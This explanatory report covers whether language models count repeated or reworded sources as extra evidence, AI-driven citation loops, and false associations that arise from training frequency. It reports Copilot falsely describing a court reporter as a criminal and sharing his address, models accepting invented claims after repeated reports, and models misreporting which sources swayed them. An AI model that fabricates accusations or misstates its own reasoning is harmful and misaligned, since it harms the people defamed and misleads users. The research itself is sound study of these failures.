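Human journalists disguise shared sources too. Metales and colleagues picked 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but had little text in common. Two researchers labelled the pairs and agreed on 225. Among those, 100 pairs were independent reports, 63 had the same source, such as an agency story or a single interview, and 62 covered different events or were unclear. This shows that different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, although the pairs aren't a random sample of the news.

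### Loops that run through AI

"Vegetative electron microscopy" isn't a real technique, yet Retraction Watch (2025) counted nearly two dozen papers that used the phrase. It has lasted much longer in the scientific literature than Juurlink thought the opioid letter would if it appeared today. He had told the BBC that the letter would be "taken apart overnight on Twitter".

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the phrase to a fault in digitised text. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. According to Gizmodo, the software that later digitised them joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another.

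Separate sources seldom make the same error, but a scanner and then a translator both seem to have produced this phrase. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of failures involving AI, attributes the phrase in papers from 2017 and 2019 to a translation mistake.

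A Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym reported the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then found more examples through Google Scholar. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, which fits the translation explanation. The publisher Elsevier defended the phrase.

By then, language models had picked it up. Snoswell and colleagues found that it persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, and ZME Science reports that it entered AI systems after 2020. The nearly two dozen known papers are a tiny amount of text compared with a model's training data. A model may learn a false phrase from little coverage, at least when hardly any other text uses the same words.

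The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anyone can check that the phrase appears in the papers, and researchers have seen models produce it. Common Crawl is only the suspected route into the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. To complete the loop, a model would have to put the phrase into a new paper that later became training text. That may well have happened, since researchers use chatbots to help write papers. Proving it for a particular paper would require the author's drafts or chat records, because a translation mistake can produce the same phrase.

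Chatbots can also retrieve pages that another AI system wrote. In October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with AI-generated articles and no human editors. In early 2026, *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, more than a dozen questions on subjects such as Iran's political structures and the British historian Richard Evans. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. Gizmodo got similar results from ChatGPT, and some social media users reported that Claude had cited it too.

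We can't tell how often this happens from nine citations in a small set of chosen questions, and a citation doesn't show that the answer was wrong. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on more obscure topics, not on those where the site was known to promote misleading information. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that the model is meant to draw on a broad range of public sources and that it shows users which ones it used.

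Grokipedia makes independent sources harder to count. Much of its content appears to come from Wikipedia, so a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias may be citing one source twice. If Wikipedia's editors later correct an error, Grokipedia's version may still contain it.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes these citations as a hazard, or plausible future harm, because no report describes concrete harm. But the entry's summary states that misinformation has already spread. An AI system wrote both the summary and the explanation of the classification.

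Gizmodo also raises the possibility of model collapse, in which models lose quality as they are trained increasingly on other models' output. A 2024 study found this effect, and performance on rarer kinds of data declined first. But when a chatbot retrieves and cites a Grokipedia page, that doesn't by itself change the model's training.

For citogenesis to run entirely through AI, a chatbot would have to invent a claim, an AI-written site would have to publish it, and a chatbot would have to cite that site. The Grokipedia reports document only the last step. Such a loop would also be harder to trace than the toaster hoax, because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, while most chatbot conversations are private.

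## Do models count repeated documents as extra evidence?

A search for "company X filter rash" could easily return several versions of one interview. By Bayes' rule, a reader should be about as confident after reading all of them as after reading the first. To test whether language models do the same, researchers write or choose the documents themselves, so they know which are copies, and vary how many copies go into the prompt.

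Such an experiment has to separate two effects. In a repetition effect, a model is more likely to accept a claim when the prompt repeats one source's statement. In a majority effect, it is more likely to accept the claim when more named sources state it. Eight news sites carrying the rash story could produce both effects, because the wording is repeated and each copy appears under a different name.

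### Repeated text and extra names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, companies and products, with the tables in each pair differing in one detail, such as a person's nationality. No model could have learned the answer in training, and the two versions were equally plausible. The prompt showed both tables and asked about the detail, and the model had to choose A or B. Each pair appeared in both orders to offset any tendency to favour one position.

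Their measure is how far the choice shifts when the prompt names the sources:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when version A comes from a government agency and version B from a social media user, the source preference is 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original 50% removes any leaning towards version A that has nothing to do with sources.

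The sources were invented too, so that no model could rely on the reputation of a real newspaper. Government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers and then individuals, with private people and social media users nearly equal. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The models also favoured a table with any named source over one marked as having none.

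Schuster and colleagues then tried to overturn this ranking by strengthening its weakest source, social media. A government agency always gave one version once, while the other version came from social media in one of three arrangements. The last column shows the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one user against one agency.

| Social media side | Users named | Times the table appears | Average change |
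|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users, sharing one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version, whether it came from two users or one. When two users shared one table, the models kept to the government's version. A model that counted sources would have reacted equally to both arrangements with two users and would not have been affected by one user's repeated table. Adding the second user to a shared table changes so little because it puts only another name in the heading, and the disputed detail still appears once. The experiment also can't rule out that a name in a heading is easy to overlook.

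Repetition also tended to outweigh the advantage of having a source. Most models favoured an unattributed table that appeared twice over an attributed one that appeared once. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training) worked better in the one small model the researchers tried it on.

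When two tables are equally plausible, the right answer is often that nobody can tell. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models. This test only compared one table with another, so it doesn't show whether models that can decline to answer would still favor a repeated table.

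### Rewordings and real web pages

Copies on the web are often reworded, and models often already have an answer to real questions, unlike invented ones. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA to study both. It contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from web pages that Google returned for them. Naphade removed addresses and dates, so the models saw only the text.

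In the main test, Naphade asked each model for its answer and then added as many as ten passages that all supported the opposite answer. The passages either came from different pages or were AI-written rewordings of a single page. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and the average number of passages it took when it did.

| Model | Changed answer: different pages | Changed answer: rewordings | Passages needed: different pages | Passages needed: rewordings |
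|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewordings of one page changed more answers than different pages did, by between 6.4 and 11.9 percentage points, but different pages took fewer passages on average to change an answer. Both results can be true because the average includes only the questions on which the model changed its answer. Suppose different pages change six answers out of ten, each after one passage. If rewordings change the same six after one passage each and a seventh after eight, their average is (6 + 8)/7, or 2, even though they took no more passages than different pages on the first six.

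Late changes of this kind are probably only part of the explanation. With one or two passages in the prompt, different pages changed more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers than rewordings did, but rewordings changed more as passages were added. A single reworded passage may change fewer answers because rewording damages the text. In a separate reading comprehension experiment, Ross and colleagues found that four small models answered fewer questions correctly from one reworded page than from the original.

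Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as if it were consensus. This is plausible, but the comparison is less conclusive than the one with tables. Each rate comes from about 200 questions, so its margin of error is roughly six points either way, although all four models show the same tendency. Some of the different pages may have drawn on the same source. They also varied in quality, since automated raters had judged three quarters of the passages in GroupQA to be weak. Ten rewordings of a strong passage could be more convincing than ten passages of mixed quality, even to a reader who ignored repetition.

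Repetition had less influence when the documents contradicted one another. Naphade started the prompt with one passage on each side and then added more passages on one side only. The models changed their answers much less often and needed more passages to do so. The effect of each additional rewording shrank quickly, and for Llama 3.1 70B different pages now had more effect than rewordings. Smaller models still sometimes gave more weight to rewordings. If a search for the rash story also retrieves the laboratory's test, the other articles may have less influence than they would alone. But a contradiction doesn't remove the effect of repetition, which Schuster and colleagues found even though all their prompts contained one.

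The order of the passages can also affect the answer. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting that answer came before the opposing one. Copies that rank together near the top of the search results can fill these early positions as well as most of the prompt.

### Judging one claim at a time

Chatbot users often ask about a single claim rather than a choice between two. Metales and colleagues, whose survey of copied news appears above, also had four models label claims true or false. Eighty of the claims were lies about invented people. Without a news report, no model accepted more than 1% of these lies. The researchers then added short reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of lies each model accepted.

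| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
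| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

Copies strongly affected the two small models. Going from one report to three identical ones changed 52 of Llama's 80 verdicts and 55 of phi4's from false to true, and changed none from true to false. The same step made no statistically significant difference to either Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so the volume of coverage hardly matters for a model like that.

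The names of the outlets mattered as well as the text. Llama accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so its response to three outlets looks like a majority effect. phi4 seemed to respond to both repetition and a majority of outlets, since it accepted 21% of the lies after one report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from three outlets. When the copies were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because three rival organisations seldom publish identical text.

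Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was also tested in the experiment with tables, where it favored a single user's table when that table appeared twice. The results probably differ because the tasks do. When a model chooses between two competing versions with no other information, even a slight preference for repeated text can decide the answer, whereas a model judging one claim can answer "false". A repetition effect in one task therefore doesn't predict how large the effect will be in another, or whether it will occur at all.

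More copies didn't always raise acceptance rates. Llama's rate fell from 71% with three copies to 55% with five and 44% with ten, and phi4's fell from 90% to 78% and then 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop. A longer prompt may explain Llama's drop, because its rate also fell to 40% when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. phi4's rate didn't fall in that test, where it was 93%. Some of phi4's answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding them only raises its rate with ten copies to 61%. phi4 may treat ten identical texts as suspicious, but the experiment didn't test this.

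Metales and colleagues also added a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Three reprints should count as one report, so the note should have returned each model to its rate in the first row. It barely changed the rates for Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell to zero, compared with 64% after one report without a note, and the model also rejected every true statement about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable, although news outlets routinely reprint agency stories. A table listing each outlet and the number of the original wire story cut Gemini's acceptance rate to 1%.

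A false note describing the copies as independent reports didn't significantly raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate, but a note describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story lowered it from 100% to 36%. An attacker would therefore gain little with this model by claiming that copies are independent. However, a developer who labelled every reprint could make it accept fewer true stories.

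Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 76% with identical copies to 100% with differently worded reports. This is partly reasonable, because identical reports are more likely to be copies, but nobody in the experiment had gathered any information.

### Where repetition made little difference

Ross and colleagues tested whether repetition helps a model answer correctly. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, giving them between one and five pages that each contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly with one page, 72.1% with five exact copies and 71.6% with five rewordings. Results for the other models were similar, except that the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, gained less than four points from repetition.

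These results don't contradict the experiments with tables, because the tasks differ. In these tests, no pages gave conflicting answers, so repetition couldn't favor one answer over another. There was also no reason to doubt the page. When the models went wrong, it was probably because they had failed to find or understand the answer, and a second copy of the page wouldn't make it clearer.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.8% of questions correctly when given a news article, a blog post, a social media post, a corporate text and an encyclopedia entry about the same event. The gain in accuracy from using this mix instead of a single page ranged from 11.2 points for the largest model to 24.0 for the smallest. Some of the added pages might have stated the answer in plainer words, so Ross and colleagues repeated the test on 252 questions after excluding every page that contained the answer's wording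 or something close to it. Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 41.7% with one page to 64.7% with five kinds of page, compared with 42.9% with five exact copies.

The five kinds of page aren't independent sources in the sense used here, because they all describe the same invented event, which nobody observed. The experiment therefore suggests a way volume could matter even if models don't count repetition as extra evidence. Retelling a claim in several formats makes a model more likely to find and state it, whether or not it is true. A blog post, an encyclopedia entry and a news story based on the customer's interview might make a model more likely to repeat the claim about the rash than three reprints would, though Ross and colleagues measured comprehension, not belief.

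In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) borrowed the design of illusory truth experiments on people. Four models each played a social media user scrolling through five short feeds, with one statement posted in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used separate runs for ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest, to test whether repetition affects judgements of truth in particular or makes everything familiar seem better.

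| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The figures are ratings of the repeated statement minus ratings of new ones. Only Gemma's pattern matches the human effect well, with its truth ratings rising most. Qwen's ratings rose on every measure, most of all on importance, which is consistent with a general preference for familiar statements. GPT-5-nano's change in truth ratings is too small to distinguish from zero, and it rated repeated posts as less interesting.

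These results are hard to compare with the others because Bouleimen and colleagues tested a post that appeared five times against statements that hadn't appeared at all. This design can detect an effect of exposure, but it can't show that later appearances add to the first, because ratings would rise even if a model gave weight only to the first. GPT-5-nano's result is the most informative, since even five appearances didn't raise its truth ratings in this setting. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself did.

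Bouleimen and colleagues point out that in an experiment published in 2023 by Lewis Griffin and others, only truth ratings rose in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The four models they tested themselves each showed a different pattern, so Griffin's finding doesn't generalise to language models as a group.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A model that counts copies as separate evidence may fail to detect that they share an origin, or it may detect this and still count them separately. Medical research is a realistic test case because one clinical trial often produces several papers. A later analysis of the same patients can add useful detail, but it shouldn't be counted as a second trial.

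Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models the first report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, along with a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial. They asked which of the other two papers was independent of the first. GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts, and also in ten attempts each on an asthma drug and a treatment for kidney disease.

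In separate conversations, GPT-5.5 received the first report and the later analysis of the same trial and assessed the medical claim on a structured form. One field recorded whether the evidence included independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 reported such corroboration in all five attempts on each of the three treatments, although both papers came from one trial. But in 45 attempts across nine topics where the added document was an exact repeat or nothing was added, it never treated the evidence as having grown.

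Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 8B, showed the same gap on at least one treatment. Two others, from the Gemma and Llama families, picked the independent trial in only half their attempts, so they hadn't recognised the shared origin.

The 15 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 cover only three treatments, so the repeated attempts show that it was consistent but don't show that the problem is common. The form also records a label rather than a degree of belief, so a model could fill in the field wrongly and still have about the right level of confidence in the claim. GPT-5.5 may also have taken "independent corroboration" to mean another paper. In the kidney disease test, the error disappeared when Krishna and colleagues spelled out the rule about papers from the same study. In each of two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five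 to none, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the separate trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma kept making the mistake in every attempt.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested more of the large commercial models on invented disputes, such as where an office keeps a reference binder. Their prompts stated which original record each message relied on. Changing one thing at a time, they repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same record, then gave that messenger a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step shifted the model's choices across 300 scenarios. Negative numbers are shifts in the opposite direction from the one the separate record caused.

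| Model | Repeated report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.4 came close to following Bayes' rule, ignoring copies and responding strongly to a separate record. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, because a repeated report and a second messenger together moved its choices by 27 points, as much as a separate record did. GPT-6 Sol moved away from the answer a report supported when the report appeared twice, which is also a mistake because an honest copy is not evidence against a claim.

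In another set of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also varied how often each source had been right before and how clear the evidence was. Whether the sources were independent still shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, but the effect on GPT-6 Sol shrank to 0.7 points. GPT-6 Sol's choices in these scenarios depended almost entirely on the sources' track records.

The gap between recognising a fact and using it was widest for track records. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and the two now disagreed. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records didn't change its choices at all. GPT-5.4 always named the better source, but the swap shifted its choices by only 6.3 points. GPT-6 Sol also always named the better source, and it switched sources after every swap.

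A model's own account of its sources is a poor guide to what influences its answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source types, the model's answer clearly contradicted the choice it made when the same types of source disagreed.

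Besides the difference in models, a likely reason that GPT-5.4 did well in the office disputes and GPT-5.5 did poorly in medicine is that Zhang and colleagues' prompts gave the origin of every message. GPT-5.5 had to work out from the papers that two of them described the same trial, and then treat this as important without a reminder. Web pages are more like the medical papers. The seven sites that reprinted or reworded the rash story may not identify its source, which was one customer's interview with a local news site.

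### How far the results apply to the strongest systems

Most of this research tests small models, but size alone doesn't remove the effect. The models that followed a repeated table included some with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In a separate test of ten Llama and Qwen models, Naphade found that documents shifted the larger models' probabilities less. On the fitted curve, the average shift falls modestly, from about 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.12 for one with 70 billion. The curve accounts for less than half of the variation between models.

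Tests with invented facts overstate how easily models would accept false claims about familiar subjects. Metales and colleagues also tried 80 claims that contradicted well-known facts. Three copies of a false report raised acceptance from 7% with no report to 24% for phi4, from 6% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those for invented people, but they show that stored knowledge doesn't fully protect a model. The results for invented people are the better guide to obscure subjects, such as a new water filter or a private person with an unusual name, because a real chatbot also has little information about them beyond what it retrieves.

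Forcing models to choose between "true" and "false" seems to understate the effect of repetition, though there has been only one direct check. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", as a real chatbot could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% of the lies about invented people true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. Without that option, copies had raised its acceptance by 12 points rather than 48, because it already accepted most of the lies after one report. With the option, phi4's acceptance rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

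Most of the experiments gave models little chance to think before answering. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of single letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget Google offers. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed almost nothing, but asked for it only after the model had given a first answer. GPT-5.5 reasoned before filling in the medical forms and still counted one trial as two. The researchers also supplied the documents in all these experiments, so none of them tested a chatbot that can search again when a story seems poorly supported.

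Results from small models on word-for-word copies don't transfer reliably to larger ones. GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats, and GPT-5.4 nearly ignored them. GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, moved away from the claims they repeated, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave them real weight. Different documents with a common origin are a more serious concern, because they misled GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both far stronger than the typical test model. They are also more likely than exact copies to reach a chatbot, since large search engines merge identical pages but often miss rewritten ones.

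## Does frequency in the training text make a model assert false links?

In the experiments above, the researchers put the repeated claim in the prompt. If a model retrieves nothing, repetition can affect it only through training. Training could also produce a false link that no document stated, if the two things appear together in the text.

### A court reporter described as a criminal

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials at the district court in Tübingen, in southern Germany. In 2024, he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how readers were receiving his articles. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot replied that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had confessed in court in a child abuse case. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. These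 descriptions were of defendants in trials he had covered. Copilot added his real address and telephone number and offered directions to his home. A transcript of a German television report, published by the video translation company alugha, records another reply calling it "unfortunate" that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

Bernklau told The Register that prosecutors twice refused to bring charges (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024). According to Heise online, they refused because no real person could count as the author. After Bavaria's data protection authority contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for three days and then came back. Later, Copilot seemed to block his name altogether. By 22 September 2024, it answered questions about the case with a prepared text that explained the error and cleared him, according to Nieman Lab's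 *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). The most recent report is Ibrahim's video *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (May 2026). According to its summary, the journalist's legal action initially failed. The summary doesn't name him, but the details match Bernklau's case.

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University who wrote the Nieman Lab article, blames co-occurrence. Bernklau's name appeared on years of articles about abuse, violence and fraud, so the words most strongly associated with it were about crime. If Thorne is right, the false association came from accurate reporting that never accused Bernklau of anything. Removing duplicates or checking facts would not have helped, because the articles were distinct and their facts were right.

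Thorne's explanation is an inference, since he had no access to the training data. The error may also have come from retrieval. A guest on the television programme said that Copilot combines Bing's search results with ChatGPT. When Bernklau tried the name of a local judge, Copilot named the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case. The judge had ruled against the actual offender, a psychotherapist, a few weeks earlier. A model is unlikely to have learned about such a recent case in training, so Copilot probably found a report online and confused the people in it. Bernklau's case therefore shows that a chatbot can accuse someone whose name appears near a crime in a text, but it doesn't show that what a model learned in training is enough to cause this.

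### Popular answers and familiar pairs

In 2023, Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* tested models without search and found that they tend to prefer words that often co-occur with the subject of a question, even when another answer is correct.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. It measured the popularity of a person or place by how many language versions of Wikipedia have a page on them, and co-occurrence by how many Wikipedia articles mention both the subject of the question and the answer. The table covers only wrong answers.

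| Question | Models | Wrong answer more popular than the right one | Wrong answer co-occurs more with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director | Five open models | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song's performer | Five open models | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Player's birthplace | Five open models | 69–79% | 33–47% |
| All three topics | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | about 40–70% | about 20–40% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones or more closely tied to the subject. The figures for films and songs only weakly support this. Most are near half, and about half of wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if the two were typically equally popular. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were typically much more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 language versions compared with 21.

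The birthplace results are more convincing. ChatGPT's wrong cities had a median of 186 language versions, compared with 75 for the right ones. Its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities, so it often repeated the same well-known places. ChatGPT got only 35% of the birthplaces right, and the open models got only 4% to 13%. When a model hasn't learned where a player comes from, it may name a city that appeared often in its training text.

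Co-occurrence was more clearly related to confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Among wrong answers about films and songs, those that co-occurred more with the subject received higher confidence. After controlling for popularity, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 for the open models and were 0.50 and 0.66 for ChatGPT. They were no weaker in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero, probably because few Wikipedia articles mention both a player and a city.

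Yet frequent co-occurrence is usually a sign that an answer is right. When Llama 3 8B named the right director, the median number of articles mentioning both the director and the film was 11. When it named the wrong one, the median was zero. A simple cut-off on this count correctly separated right from wrong answers 88% of the time for films and 87% for songs, compared with 82% and 81% for the models' own confidence. A model that relies on familiar pairs will therefore be right more often than one that ignores them, but it will go wrong when the familiar pair answers a different question. For example, it may name a film's producer when asked for the director.

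All of these results are correlations. Ni and colleagues couldn't see the models' training text, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in, and they didn't change how often any pair appeared. To show that frequency causes errors, researchers have to control the text they train a model on.

### How common facts overshadow rarer ones

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial text that contained no false statements. The models still made errors when two sets of statements shared most of their words and one set was much larger, an effect the paper calls overshadowing. In an example from an existing model, the model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un" because the words "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

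Suppose the training text contains 100 true statements that company Y's old water filter leaks and 10 true statements that its new one works. The relative popularity *P* is the size of the larger set of statements divided by the size of the smaller, here 100/10 = 10.

The relative hallucination rate *R* compares two probabilities:

*R* = P("leaks" | new filter) / P("leaks" | old filter)

The top is the probability of the false answer about the new filter, and the bottom is the probability of the same answer where it is true. If *R* is 0, the model never confuses the two filters. If *R* is 1, it gives the false answer about the new filter as readily as it gives the true answer about the old one. Zhang and colleagues found that *R* rises with the logarithm of *P*:

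*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here α sets how steeply the error rate rises, and *P*₀ is the ratio at which it would be zero. Both depend on the experiment. For example, if α = 0.3, *P*₀ = 1 and logarithms are to base 10, then *R* is 0.3 when *P* is 10. If the model answers correctly about the old filter 90% of the time, the false answer that the new filter leaks appears in 0.3 × 90%, or 27%, of responses. If the number of statements about the old filter grows to 1,000, *P* is 100 and *R* is 0.6, so the false answer appears in 54% of responses. Each tenfold increase in coverage of the old filter adds 27 points. With the original 100 statements about the old filter, publishing 90 more about the new one would lower *P* to 1 and *R* to zero.

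The formula can hold only over a limited range, because *R* would be negative for *P* below *P*₀ and would eventually exceed 1 as *P* grows. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of relationship for two other quantities. One is relative length *L*, the length of the whole phrase divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. "Company Y's new filter" has four words and only "new" sets it apart, so *L* is 4. The longer the shared part, the more easily a model overlooks the distinguishing word. When they asked GPT-4o in one short sentence how likely it was that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive, it answered 0%. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, still including a dead cat, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

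Common facts also overshadowed rare ones more in larger models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these models' greater tendency to compress and generalise. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. The finding concerns one kind of error, so it doesn't mean that larger models are less accurate overall.

Since the researchers changed one quantity at a time, these experiments show that relative frequency can cause false links. The law also held for models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. Its predictions missed the actual error rates by an average of 8% (about four percentage points for an actual rate of 50%). The evidence for real web text is again a correlation. Zhang and colleagues examined Olmo, an open model with public training data, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge. They note that nobody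 can yet count precisely how often real training text expresses a given fact, because there are so many ways to phrase it.

An overshadowed fact may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues' method computes the next-word probabilities twice, once with the full question and once with the overlooked word hidden, then favours answers that are more likely when the word is included. Suppose "Kim Jong Un" has a probability of 50% with the word "singer" in the question and 60% without it, while a real singer's name has 20% with it and 2% without it. The word makes the singer ten times as likely and Kim slightly less likely, so the method picks the singer. The method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on one set of questions about dates and times, so the model must have stored at least some of the facts it had failed to produce.

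Overshadowing may explain Bernklau's case. Court reports contain many sentences that connect a crime with the person who committed it, and few that explain that the name at the top belongs to the reporter. Nobody has tested this explanation on his articles.

### Why familiar errors look like knowledge inside the model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's internal activity looks much the same when it asserts a false association as when it recalls a fact. This similarity makes it harder for software to catch the false association before the user sees it.

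A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word. Earlier research had traced how a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". The early layers gather information about Obama at the position of his name, the middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers extract the city. But Obama's name also often appears with "Chicago", and if the upper layers extract that city, the same steps produce a false answer. If a model has learned nothing about a person, it has little information to gather or carry, so its answer is a guess based on the form of the sentence.

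The mistake is easy to make. Cheang and colleagues' own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He worked and taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. They classed an error as associated if blocking changed the wrong answer's probabilities more than it changed those of the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. The table gives the results for Llama.

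| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of all answers, least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of all answers, most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |
| Detection from internal states | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Detection from the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals after training on such errors | 33% | 82% |

The detection score is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors caught most unassociated errors but did poorly on associated ones. The answer's probability was no help in detecting associated errors, because it was as high for them as for correct answers. Training the model to refuse also worked poorly. A model trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors refused 82% of new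 questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right.

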